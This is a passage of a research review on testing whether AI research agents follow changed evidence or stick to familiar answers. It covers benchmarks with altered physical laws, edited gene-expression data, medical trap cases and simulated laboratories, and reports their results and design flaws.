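Ning and colleagues ran the protocol with DeepSeek models. In the database task, the agent chose indexes to reduce the work of answering queries. In the catalyst task, it searched 32,768 simulated recipes. In the yacht and ionosphere tasks, which concern machine learning directly, the agent estimated how 16 versions of a training pipeline would perform on a real dataset, after seeing two results and measuring eight more. The versions differed in four on/off choices, such as scaling the data. In the knapsack task, the agent packed items under several limits.

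| Task | Original score | Score needed to match | Best score without results | Matches with true feedback | Matches with neutral feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Yacht | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ionosphere | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Knapsack | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.936 | Not run | Not run |

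On the knapsack task, a fresh agent without the original run's results slightly beat the original score, so that score is no evidence that the experiments were necessary. The second gate is for cases like this. On the other four tasks, none of the 96 agents matched the original.

The protocol classed the feedback evidence as inconclusive for yacht and ionosphere. It requires the lower confidence limit on the difference in success rates to reach 0.30, and the limits were −0.078 and 0.094, respectively. A further check of whether neutral messages themselves disturb the agent was incomplete for yacht and narrowly missed its margin for ionosphere. The 0.30 requirement is strict. The yacht result fell short of it even though all nine successes came with true feedback, which would happen only about once in 500 experiments if true feedback made no difference.

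A more serious problem is that the evaluation program copies the measured values into the agent's answer for these two tasks, so an agent would gain from the measurements even if it never read them. Copying them in and filling the gaps with a crude average gives 0.299 for yacht and 0.426 for ionosphere, well below the scores needed. But an agent with good prior guesses for the gaps might come closer, so the feedback effect does not measure only learning.

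These agents responded to feedback much more strongly than the gene-screen agents, probably because they had less prior knowledge to rely on. Models learn a lot in training about which genes affect the immune system but nothing about the best recipe for a simulated catalyst. The database and catalyst tasks therefore show that agents can use results when they have little prior knowledge, but not what happens when results conflict with strong prior knowledge.

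### What shuffling cannot test

Shuffling removes information, whereas a counterfactual variant supplies information that points against the known technique. Take the earlier example of an agent that is 95% sure batch normalization helps and whose comparisons point the right way 80% of the time. Suppose it runs ten comparisons and gets the typical outcome in each setting:

| Setting | Comparisons for the layer | Comparisons against it | Probability that the layer fails |
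|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, true results | 8 | 2 | About 0.001% |
| Original task, shuffled results | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Counterfactual variant, true results | 2 | 8 | 99.5% |

When the results are shuffled, an agent that weighs the evidence correctly keeps the layer, as does one that ignores the evidence, so the two can be distinguished only in the counterfactual variant.

A drop in score after shuffling is also compatible with persistence. An agent might use its results to tune the learning rate but never reconsider batch normalization, even in a task where the layer fails. Shuffling would spoil the tuning and lower the agent's score, which would show only that the agent uses its results for something.

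Shuffled results can also look wrong. An agent that trains the same network twice and gets 60% and then 85% has good reason to distrust the scores and rely on what it already knows. It would then perform much like an agent that never read them. A research agent that writes its own training code could notice the problem sooner, because the reported score would not match its training log. In a counterfactual variant built by changing the task, the results are genuine and repeatable, so further experiments confirm that the technique fails. Researchers who edit scientific data to reverse a known answer aim for the same consistency.

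## Physical laws changed away from the textbook

Simulated physics can easily supply consistent evidence against a textbook law, because a program can follow an invented law as exactly as a real one. The agent receives a table of measurements or chooses its own experiments, and it has to state the law that produced the results. That law is a slightly altered version of a famous one. For example, gravity might weaken with distance as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r², so that doubling the distance divides the force by 4.9 instead of 4. The world that obeys the textbook law is the original task, the altered world is the counterfactual variant, and the textbook law serves as the known technique.

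*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks with altered physical laws in 12 areas of physics. In one of them, the force between two masses falls as 1/r^1.5. The hidden law may stand alone or be part of a simple or complex system that the agent also has to work out. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), an answer succeeds mainly if it is algebraically equivalent to the hidden law. Paper Notes' *NewtonBench*, a third-party summary, reports that GPT-5 did best, with 75.9% of the laws correct overall but only 40.3% in the complex systems. Since every task has an altered law, the drop reflects the difficulty of the system rather than the strength of the model's prior.

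Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, analyzed the failures of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench. Most often, it made claims that its own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, it identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. This is persistence as the term is used here, although the hypothesis was not necessarily the textbook law. They then gave agents a running record of each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Failures to revise became less common, and accuracy on NewtonBench rose by up to 19.9% relative to the best competing method.

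*NewtonBench* has drawn criticism for being too close to the textbook. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive physics tests mostly change the parameters of known laws and tell the agent which variables matter, which leaves the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Small changes are an advantage, however, for the narrower question of whether an agent gives up a familiar answer, because that answer stays plausible.

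### Original and altered laws side by side

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, paired each altered law with its original. Their benchmark has 20 historical laws, such as Coulomb's law of electric force, and 24 temporal laws from journal papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026. The models' reported knowledge cutoffs are no later than April 2026, so a model may recall a historical law but should not be able to recall a temporal one. Both versions of a law have the same inputs, ranges and instructions. Agents worked under three protocols:

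- Prior-only gives the agent a description of the task and no observations.
- Fixed gives it four observations that the designers chose in advance.
- Adaptive lets it choose experiments one step at a time, with no preset limit. Before each experiment it must state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each and the result that each predicts. It may submit an answer only when its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a threshold.

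The scoring compares the agent's formula with the simulator on hidden inputs. For a prediction ŷ and a true value y, the scaled error is

e = |ŷ − y| / (a + λ|y|)

where a and λ set the absolute and relative tolerance. The weak standard requires e to be at most 1 on every hidden input. The strict standard also requires the formula to match the true expression exactly.

Under the strict standard and the Fixed protocol, agents that had to find the law without candidate formulas succeeded on average on 58.6% of the original historical laws and none of the altered ones. On temporal laws, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 21.3% for the originals and 8.9% for the altered versions. Averaging the nine models' separately listed results gives somewhat lower figures (52.4%, 17.0% and 8.6%) but the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors may keep the models from accepting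 altered laws.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, complicate that reading.

| Laws | Fixed, weak | Fixed, strict | Adaptive, weak | Adaptive, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | 20.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Temporal, original | 90.3% | 20.8% | 100.0% | 19.4% |
| Temporal, altered | 41.7% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

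When Astra chose its own experiments, its success rate on altered temporal laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7%. That is 12 successes instead of 7 in 72 attempts, which could be chance. Under the weak standard, the same change of protocol raised its successes from 30 to 71.

Zhao and colleagues also checked that each original formula fails the prediction test in the altered world, and that each altered formula fails it in the original world. An agent that passes the weak standard in the altered world therefore cannot have submitted the textbook law. By this measure, when Astra chose its own experiments, it gave up the textbook law in at least 57 of 60 attempts on altered historical laws, but it wrote down the exact altered formula only once. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without having the form of the true law.

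The instructions helped by warning the agent that the simulated world "may differ from familiar laws". Agents in an ordinary research task get no such warning, and a warning can also lead an agent to report changes that don't exist. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a scene that could catch such false reports. Fourteen of its 15 basic scenes each change one law. The other serves as a null variant, with ordinary physics and a gray tile that has no effect on how objects move.

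### Altered laws are also harder laws

Under the Fixed protocol, all nine models scored zero on the altered historical laws by the strict standard. Models of very different ability rarely get exactly the same score on a task that some of them can solve, so four observations may not have been enough.

Coulomb's law gives the force from two charges and the distance between them. If an agent assumes only that the force is a constant multiplied by some power of each input, it has four unknowns, and four noise-free observations are just enough to find them. Zhao and colleagues list three changes to this law. The exponent on distance goes from −2 to −1, a new power of 1.20 appears, and the two charges interact in a new way. These changes appear to apply together. Each extra term adds unknowns, so four observations are no longer enough to determine the exact formula unless the agent guesses its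 form. Under the original law, the agent can recall the formula and needs the observations only to confirm it.

The temporal laws make the same point without a famous answer. One of them gives the temperature at which davemaoite, a mineral in the Earth's lower mantle, changes its crystal structure:

T = 533 + 2.4P

Here T is in kelvin and P is the pressure, from 36 to 124 gigapascals. The altered version replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)²/88. This leaves the temperature unchanged at both ends of the range, but at 80 gigapascals it gives 672 K instead of 725 K. An agent can determine the original straight line from two observations but needs a third, somewhere in the middle, to determine the altered curve, so even an agent with no knowledge of minerals would find the altered version harder.

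None of the nine models found the exact form of any temporal law without observations, so they were not simply reciting the originals. Success still fell from 21.3% to 8.9% when Zhao and colleagues altered the laws. Most of that drop probably comes from difficulty or a general preference for simple formulas, rather than memory of the particular law.

A model can also score low because it chooses poor experiments. Under the weak standard, GPT-5.6 Terra's success on altered temporal laws fell from 30.6% with preset observations to 5.6% when it chose its own. On the original laws it fell from 63.9% to 26.4%, so the model had difficulty choosing experiments whether or not the law had been altered. With the Adaptive protocol, successes on altered temporal laws also took more experiments, mostly between 9 and 64, compared with three to six for most successes on the original laws.

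A separate setting in SciGame removes much of the difficulty. In this setting, which Zhao and colleagues call Identification, the agent receives both formulas, combined as

G(x) = (1 − s) · g(x) + s · g′(x)

where g is the original law and g′ the altered one. The simulator sets s to either 0 or 1, and the agent has to work out which. With no observations, Astra's answer passed the weak standard for 98.3% of the original historical laws and none of the altered ones, so its prior strongly favoured the textbook. The table shows what happened when models saw four observations.

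| Model | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Temporal, original | Temporal, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 36.1% |
| K2-Horizon | 83.3% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% | 72.2% |

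Four observations were enough for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to completely overcome their prior on historical laws. The four weaker models lost 38 to 50 points when the historical law was altered, but only 11 to 25 points on temporal laws. This is the best evidence in SciGame that a familiar answer hurts performance, because the agent no longer has to invent the altered formula and the loss is greater where the original is famous.

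This evidence is still not conclusive, because a model that does no arithmetic and chooses the textbook formula by default will also do well on the originals and badly on the altered laws. Such a model is relying on its prior, but it may do so because it can't do the calculation, not because it does the calculation and discards the result. The two collections also alter the laws in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so their performance gaps are only roughly comparable.

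### Measuring how well models know the original

If familiarity with a law causes the failures, agents should do worse on altered versions of the laws they know best. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured familiarity directly in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each problem, they described the input and output variables to a model, showed it no data and asked for the formula five times. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched the best published formula.

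This recall audit tested 14 models on 118 problems. All 14 recalled the formula for 11 problems, some but not all did for 61, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, at 44.1%.

In the SciLaws-Parallel part of the benchmark, agents then investigated a simulated version of each problem. Huang and colleagues had changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose with distance. They fitted the new formula to the real data and added realistic noise. Agents started with no observations and could make only a limited number of queries. A language model judged the answers, giving half marks for the published form and full marks for the complete hidden law.

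| Problems | Runs that found at least the published form | Runs that found the complete law |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled by all models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Recalled by no model | 61% | 12–13% |

Memory helped agents find the published form but made almost no difference to whether they found the added terms. If a famous formula kept agents from seeing those terms, they should have found the complete law less often in the first row. The averages hide cases like the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. All 14 models found its published form, but none found the added structure.

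Familiarity may still have a weaker effect. Among the runs that reached the published form, about one in seven went on to find the complete law when every model knew the formula, compared with one in five when none did. However, the runs that worked out an unknown formula from data probably came from stronger models or easier problems, which would also produce this difference. The choice of model mattered far more than familiarity. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of all problems and 39% of those that no model recalled, while GPT-4o-mini never found it.

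SciLaws-Parallel also differs from SciGame in that the published formula remains part of the true law, so an agent that stops there has a partly correct answer. A changed task in which a known technique still helps a little would be similar.

Another way to separate familiarity from difficulty is to keep the law fixed and change what the agent knows about it. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulated physics tasks by controlling how much prior knowledge the agent receives. The numbered version of the shoe task works the same way.

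### A drag law and a gravity law

Chauhan, whose odds formula appeared earlier, built Synthetic Universes, which has six families of simulated worlds. Each family pairs a world that follows a textbook law with one that follows an altered version. The agent, Claude Code with scientific Python tools, receives a table of observations and reports a law. The instructions use neutral variable names, so the agent never reads the word "gravity".

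Two separate tests follow. One runs the law forward on a later stretch of the same motion and on a new starting position, and passes it if the normalized error stays below 0.10 on both. The other checks whether the law has the same mathematical form as the one that generated the data. The altered worlds gave these results:

| Family | Familiar law | Altered law | Predicted well | Recovered the law |
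|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Force falls as r² | Force falls as r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Drag grows as speed | Drag grows as speed^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | Force grows as distance | Force grows as distance^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Standard swing | Extra force at larger angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conservation | Under audit | Under audit | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Coupling | Under audit | Under audit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

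Chauhan planned 60 trials and had graded 22, only two of which were on famous worlds. The agent passed both tests on both famous worlds, but two trials are far too few to show that the altered law caused the failures elsewhere. Chauhan acknowledges this and makes no claim about how large any effect of prior knowledge is.

In one drag run, the agent fitted the exponent as a free parameter and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The linear law then passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084, so a benchmark that scored only predictions would have counted the run as a success. This run is the closest the study comes to a case of persistence, because the agent's own fit contradicted the law it reported.

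In the gravity task, the same agent could give up a famous law, and four of five runs recovered an exponent near 2.3. In one run, it rejected the familiar exponent of 2 because the orbit precessed, meaning that its long axis gradually turned. Under 1/r², a planet retraces the same ellipse, but under 1/r^2.3, a nearly circular orbit turns by about 70° between one closest approach and the next. This visibly changes the shape of the path, whereas an object simply slows down under either drag law. Only one of the five runs passed the prediction test, which Chauhan thinks may be because small errors in the fitted constants built up over several orbits.

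### Could the data have shown the difference?

Preferring the simpler of two laws is often good scientific practice, so the drag run counts against the agent only if the data clearly favoured the altered law. Chauhan's check for this fits both kinds of law to the same observations with a numerical optimizer and compares them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes extra parameters:

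BIC = N · ln(E + ε) + k · ln N

margin = BIC(familiar) − BIC(altered)

N is the number of observations, E is the mean squared error of the best fit after scaling, k is the number of fitted parameters, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A positive margin favours the altered family.

The penalty is necessary because the altered family includes the familiar law as a special case. Setting the free exponent to 1 gives linear drag, so the altered family never fits worse than linear drag and almost always fits slightly better, even when linear drag is true. With the penalty for one extra parameter, the altered family is selected only if it reduces the error by more than about 4.5% with 100 observations, or about 14% with 20.

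Suppose that with 100 observations the free exponent reduces the error by 10%. The margin is then 5.9. Half the margin is roughly how far the log-odds should move towards the altered law, so an agent that started out 95% sure of the textbook law should end up at about even odds, and reporting the linear law would be defensible. If the error fell by 30%, the margin would be 31, and reporting the linear law would mean ignoring overwhelming evidence.

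Chauhan counts a world as identifiable only if the fitted altered law also passes the same prediction tests as the agent's law. The optimizer receives both families of formulas in advance and the agent does not, so an agent may fail on an identifiable world just because it never thought of the right kind of formula. Chauhan had not finished running the check and reports no results from it, so it is unknown which of the drag, spring and pendulum worlds were identifiable.

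The range of the observations matters as much as their number. If an object slows only from full speed to 90% of it, the ratio between the forces the two drag laws predict changes by about 6%, and a slightly different constant can hide most of that change. If it slows to 10%, the ratio changes by a factor of four. Chauhan planned 40 further runs that would keep the law fixed and widen this kind of range, by following orbits for longer and stretching springs further. If agents recovered the altered law more often as the range widened, that would be good evidence that they weigh the observations. It would also help to test equation-finding programs that know no physics on the same worlds. If they failed too, that would suggest that the task is hard even without a prior. Chauhan had not run either experiment.

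The conservation family failed for a different reason. The agent had to find a quantity that stays constant through a series of events, and the designers intended the altered world to have an unfamiliar one. Several agents independently reported s·v², which has the form of kinetic energy with s in place of mass. This answer resembled the textbook one but was correct, because s·v² was constant to within numerical error. The designers had not planned for the simulation to conserve it.

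Without an audit, these trials would have looked like the clearest cases of recall in the study. The machine learning equivalent would be a variant in which batch normalization still helps in a way the designer overlooked, so an agent that keeps it is right. Chauhan excluded the conservation family from the main conclusions and now requires two checks before it can return. The intended conserved quantities must be independent, meaning none can be calculated from the others. A library of simple alternatives such as s·v² must also fail on newly generated events, unless the designer has accepted them as correct answers.

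## Biological and medical data edited to contradict the known answer

A tester can also make real data contradict a well-known answer by editing the files before the agent sees them. Zhang and Li did this with single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. Their questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark that gives the agent a published study's data files and a multiple-choice question about its findings, such as which of four genes marks a given cell type.

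Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions can be settled by a single calculation on the files. Zhang and Li pre-registered this calculation, the reference statistic, for each question. For a marker gene question, the statistic is the gene's average activity in the cell type minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the option with the highest value. The original data did not support the benchmark's official answer in four of the 22 questions, so Zhang and Li dropped those and kept 18.

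### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

For each question, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the files:

- An *evidence-preserving* edit shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the donors. The data still support the same answer, so this version is a null variant.
- An *evidence-withdrawing* edit removes something the calculation needs, for example by deleting the gene in question. The data no longer support any of the options.
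- An *evidence-reversing* edit makes a different option the supported answer, for example by swapping the values of two genes or by removing many cells of the most common type. This version is a counterfactual variant.

They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked, and removed metadata that could reveal it. The agents had the same instructions for every version and no web access.

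The run in which an agent named a missing gene comes from one of these sets. The question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. On the original files, all 16 runs by six agents correctly answered PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted that gene, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". It could rule out the other three because they are well-known markers of other cells. All 16 runs still answered PECAM1, although the three by Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported that the question could not be answered from the data. When Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, the data supported PAX7, but only five of the 16 runs chose it.

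### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the versions into one measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA). A correct answer counts only if the agent also reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it reverses:

EGA = P( a = k and (a_w ≠ a or flag) and a_r = k′ )

Here a is the agent's answer on the original files, a_w its answer with the evidence withdrawn, and a_r its answer with the evidence reversed. The official answer is k, and k′ is the option that the reversed files support. "Flag" means that the agent states that, without the evidence, the files do not support an answer. On the tendon question, accuracy was 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16.

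The table gives the results for all 18 questions, with three runs per model on each version. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
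| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% with only the question and some background on the study. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation between runs does not explain the gap, because answers agreed 98% of the time after an evidence-preserving edit, the same rate as between two runs on the original files.

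The least accurate model, Haiku, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't report anything missing, so the new answer could be a guess. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of the measure that requires the agent to report the missing evidence. With so few agents, the reversed ranking could also be due to chance.

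### Why the ordinary score rewards the old answer

The benchmark compares each answer with a fixed key, even when the files have changed. After a reversal, it therefore gives full marks to an agent that keeps the original answer and none to one that follows the new data. Zhang and Li measured the probability that a run that followed the reversal would outscore one that did not, counting ties as half. The probability was 0.11, whereas a good score would put it near 1.

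A language model that graded the whole analysis did no better (0.12), because it had the same answer key. When Zhang and Li told it that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the figure rose to 0.83.

The multiple-choice format also accounts for much of the apparent failure on withdrawn evidence, but little of the failure on reversed evidence. After a withdrawal, only 35% of the Claude runs stated that the data could not decide the question, and 84% of those still gave the original answer, because the agents had to pick something and it was usually the best guess. Zhang and Li therefore added an option for insufficient data. Agents never chose it on the original files, but they chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal, and the credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. After a reversal, where the data do support an answer,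 the credit fell only from 30% to 21%.

### When it is reasonable to distrust the file

An agent can have good reason to keep the original answer after the data are reversed. Swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell produces the same file as swapping the two genes' names. Suppose, using invented figures, that one file in 1,000 has two mislabeled genes and that a textbook marker fails in one tissue in 100,000. An agent that finds PAX7 active in blood vessel cells should then consider a labeling error 100 times more likely than a real biological exception. The tendon question is also about which gene the researchers used, and editing the file doesn't change that.

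The gene RHO is normally active in the eye's rod cells, but Zhang and Li moved its activity to the cones in the data. One Sonnet agent found the activity in the cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Its diagnosis was close to the truth, since Zhang and Li had altered that column.

But Zhang and Li found that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals 61% of the time overall, and 67% of the time when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and so gave them less reason to suspect an error. Suspicion of the file can therefore explain some of the persistence, but probably not most of it. The machine learning variants described earlier avoid much of this problem because the agent can repeat a surprising experiment, whereas Zhang and Li's agents could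 not measure the cells again.

### Hiding the gene names

If knowledge of famous genes keeps agents from following the data, removing that knowledge should help. Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a code such as G21386, consistently in the files, the question and the options. The measurements stayed the same, and the reference statistic supported the same option as before. The numbered version of the shoe task uses the same method. These are the combined results for the Claude models:

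| Measure | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Kept credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When the names were removed, accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could analyse the files. With the names removed, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs. For the two GPT models, this rate rose from 53% to 93% in one and 87% in the other.

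Evidence-grounded accuracy rose less because agents could still choose by elimination. They ruled out three of the coded genes and picked the fourth because it was missing. Deleting the gene reveals the answer to a multiple-choice question, even to an agent that knows no biology.

Zhang and Li caution that hiding gene names removes other cues as well as the prior. An agent can use a gene's name to infer what the gene does and judge whether a measurement is plausible. If it sees only G21386, it has no reason to suspect a labeling error, so it should follow the data even if it would have had good reason to distrust the same numbers with names attached. The experiment shows that names make agents less responsive to the data, but not how much of this effect comes from agents sticking to recalled answers rather than reasonably doubting the data.

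If a strong prior caused agents to persist with the known answer, they should have followed the reversal less often when they had answered the question correctly without data. In the same data, they followed it more often, in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. However, questions differ in many ways besides how well the agent knows the answer. Hiding the names is a better test because it compares the same ten questions with and without names.

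Zhang and Li also ran four synthetic genetics problems, where prior knowledge offers little help. The Claude models' answers changed as the edited data required 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). Here the agents struggled with the analysis itself, and Opus passed 42% of the original problems while Haiku passed none.

### Questions that need no data

Agents can also do well on tasks outside single-cell biology without opening the data files. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the files from language models on three data science benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, so the models kept more than half of their performance. On DAEval it fell by 86.8%, which suggests that most of that benchmark's questions require the data.

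For their own collection, Nie and colleagues ran five leading models on each question without its files and discarded the question if at least three answered correctly. On QRData, filtering lowered the accuracy of models with access to the files by up to about 21% in relative terms. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since questions that models can answer without the files are probably among the easier ones.

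This filter makes an ordinary benchmark harder, but it would remove the questions needed for a counterfactual test. The Claude models could usually answer 15 of Zhang and Li's 18 questions without data, so an edited file can contradict answers they already know. The same filter could also remove the original batch normalization task, the starting point for the variant in which the layer fails.

### One changed line in a medical history

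*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. Its name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit that Luchins demonstrated with his water jars. Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap repeats most of the control's text but changes the details that distinguish two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis is different.

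In one control case, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain and is short of breath. He and a family member have both had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The trap case changes only his own history, from pneumothorax to deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a clot that has reached the lungs. The model in the example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

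The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = P( trap diagnosis = control diagnosis | control diagnosis correct )

The last column below covers only the pairs where the model got the control case right. It is the share of pairs that a model got entirely right, divided by the share of control cases it got right.

| Model | Control cases correct | Bias Trap Rate | Traps solved, given a correct control |
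|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Lingshu (medical), 7 billion parameters | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21% |
| Lingshu (medical), 32 billion parameters | 27.7% | 54.2% | 22% |

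Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with model size. They suggest that larger models have stronger priors, which make them more likely to overlook contrary evidence.

The table supports the first claim, since the share of traps solved hardly changes with size among the Qwen3 and Lingshu models. Support for the second claim is weaker. The Bias Trap Rate rises with size for Lingshu but falls for Qwen3, and the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini do not publish their models' sizes. The small Lingshu model has the lowest rate in the table, but it solved no more traps than the large one. It more often gave a third diagnosis that was also wrong, just as Haiku gained credit by changing its answer. A measure that counts only how often a model goes back to the old answer rewards inconsistency.

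It is also uncertain how strongly each trap case supports its official diagnosis. A previous clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would order a scan. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%, but they were judging whether the stated diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than making the diagnosis unaided.

### A laboratory whose true state changes

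Wan and Zhu (2026) report a contrary result in *TwinLab-Bench*. Their 52 tasks simulate real laboratories. The tested agent receives the notes, data and provisional conclusions that a laboratory had at some point in its work. It then designs its own experiments within a budget and describes them in ordinary language. A second agent looks up the results in the laboratory's full records or calculates them with programs fitted to those records. A third agent compares the first agent's final report with what the laboratory later discovered.

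To check for memorized answers, Wan and Zhu changed the true state of the laboratory in some tasks and left the handoff word for word the same. They took each new state from a documented case of the same kind of problem.

Wan and Zhu built 11 altered states. They excluded one because the agent never ran an experiment that touched the changed part. In eight of the remaining ten, the agent's conclusion followed the altered state. In the other two, it got only the direction of the change right or reached a consistent conclusion without verifying it. The agent did not mention the original study in any run.

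Other checks suggest that the agents relied on their experiments. Without tools, Opus 5.5 could not recall the published conclusion of any of the 52 tasks, and it worked out the answer to only two. For 33 tasks, the handoff lacked the decisive data. Opus and a DeepSeek model passed none of these without a budget for experiments, but with the normal budget, 28 of them were passed by at least one agent.

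Even so, Opus 5.5 averaged only 40.2 out of 100 on the benchmark, and its most common serious error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule it out. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters came out about 30% too low because a tiny transfer delivered only about 70% of the sample. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested that transfer.

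### Why the results differ

| Test | Success without the evidence | Followed the changed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gene questions, names shown (Claude models) | 87% | 58% |
| Ten gene questions, names hidden (Claude models) | 27% | 93% |
| Medical trap cases (GPT-5) | Not measured | 29% |
| Altered laboratories | 0 of 33 unaltered tasks | 8 of 10 |

The difference between the results from the altered laboratories and the named single-cell questions could be chance. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of the reversals in Zhang and Li's 18 questions, and an agent that followed each change with that probability would follow at least eight out of ten about 15% of the time.

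If the difference is real, it is most likely due to how strong the models' prior is. Models can answer most of the single-cell questions from memory, but they can recall almost nothing about the findings of Wan and Zhu's laboratories. The laboratories are therefore similar to the gene questions with the names hidden, where Opus followed every reversal.

The changes also differ in plausibility. Wan and Zhu's new states are problems that have occurred in real laboratories, and their handoffs contain provisional conclusions that the agent usually has to question. Zhang and Li's swaps produce files that contradict basic biology, and their task gives the agent no reason to expect anything unusual.

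Being able to experiment probably matters too. An agent that doubts a reading in a simulated laboratory can use some of its budget to repeat it or test another explanation. The medical models had only a written case with one or two details changed, and could not ask for a scan. But access to data is not enough by itself, since Zhang and Li's agents could run any analysis and still often kept the original answer.

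Nobody has separated these explanations, but Wan and Zhu could by altering a laboratory whose published result the models have memorized. If agents still followed their own readings there, the chance to experiment would matter more than the strength of the prior.

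## A default action that stops working, and how long it is reasonable to persist

To count persistence as a mistake, a tester has to know how much evidence should have been enough to justify stopping. Zhang and Li could not calculate this for their gene questions, because nobody knows how often a textbook marker gene fails. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing everything their models learned from, so they knew both the prior and the correct response to each failure.

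### A key that may have jammed

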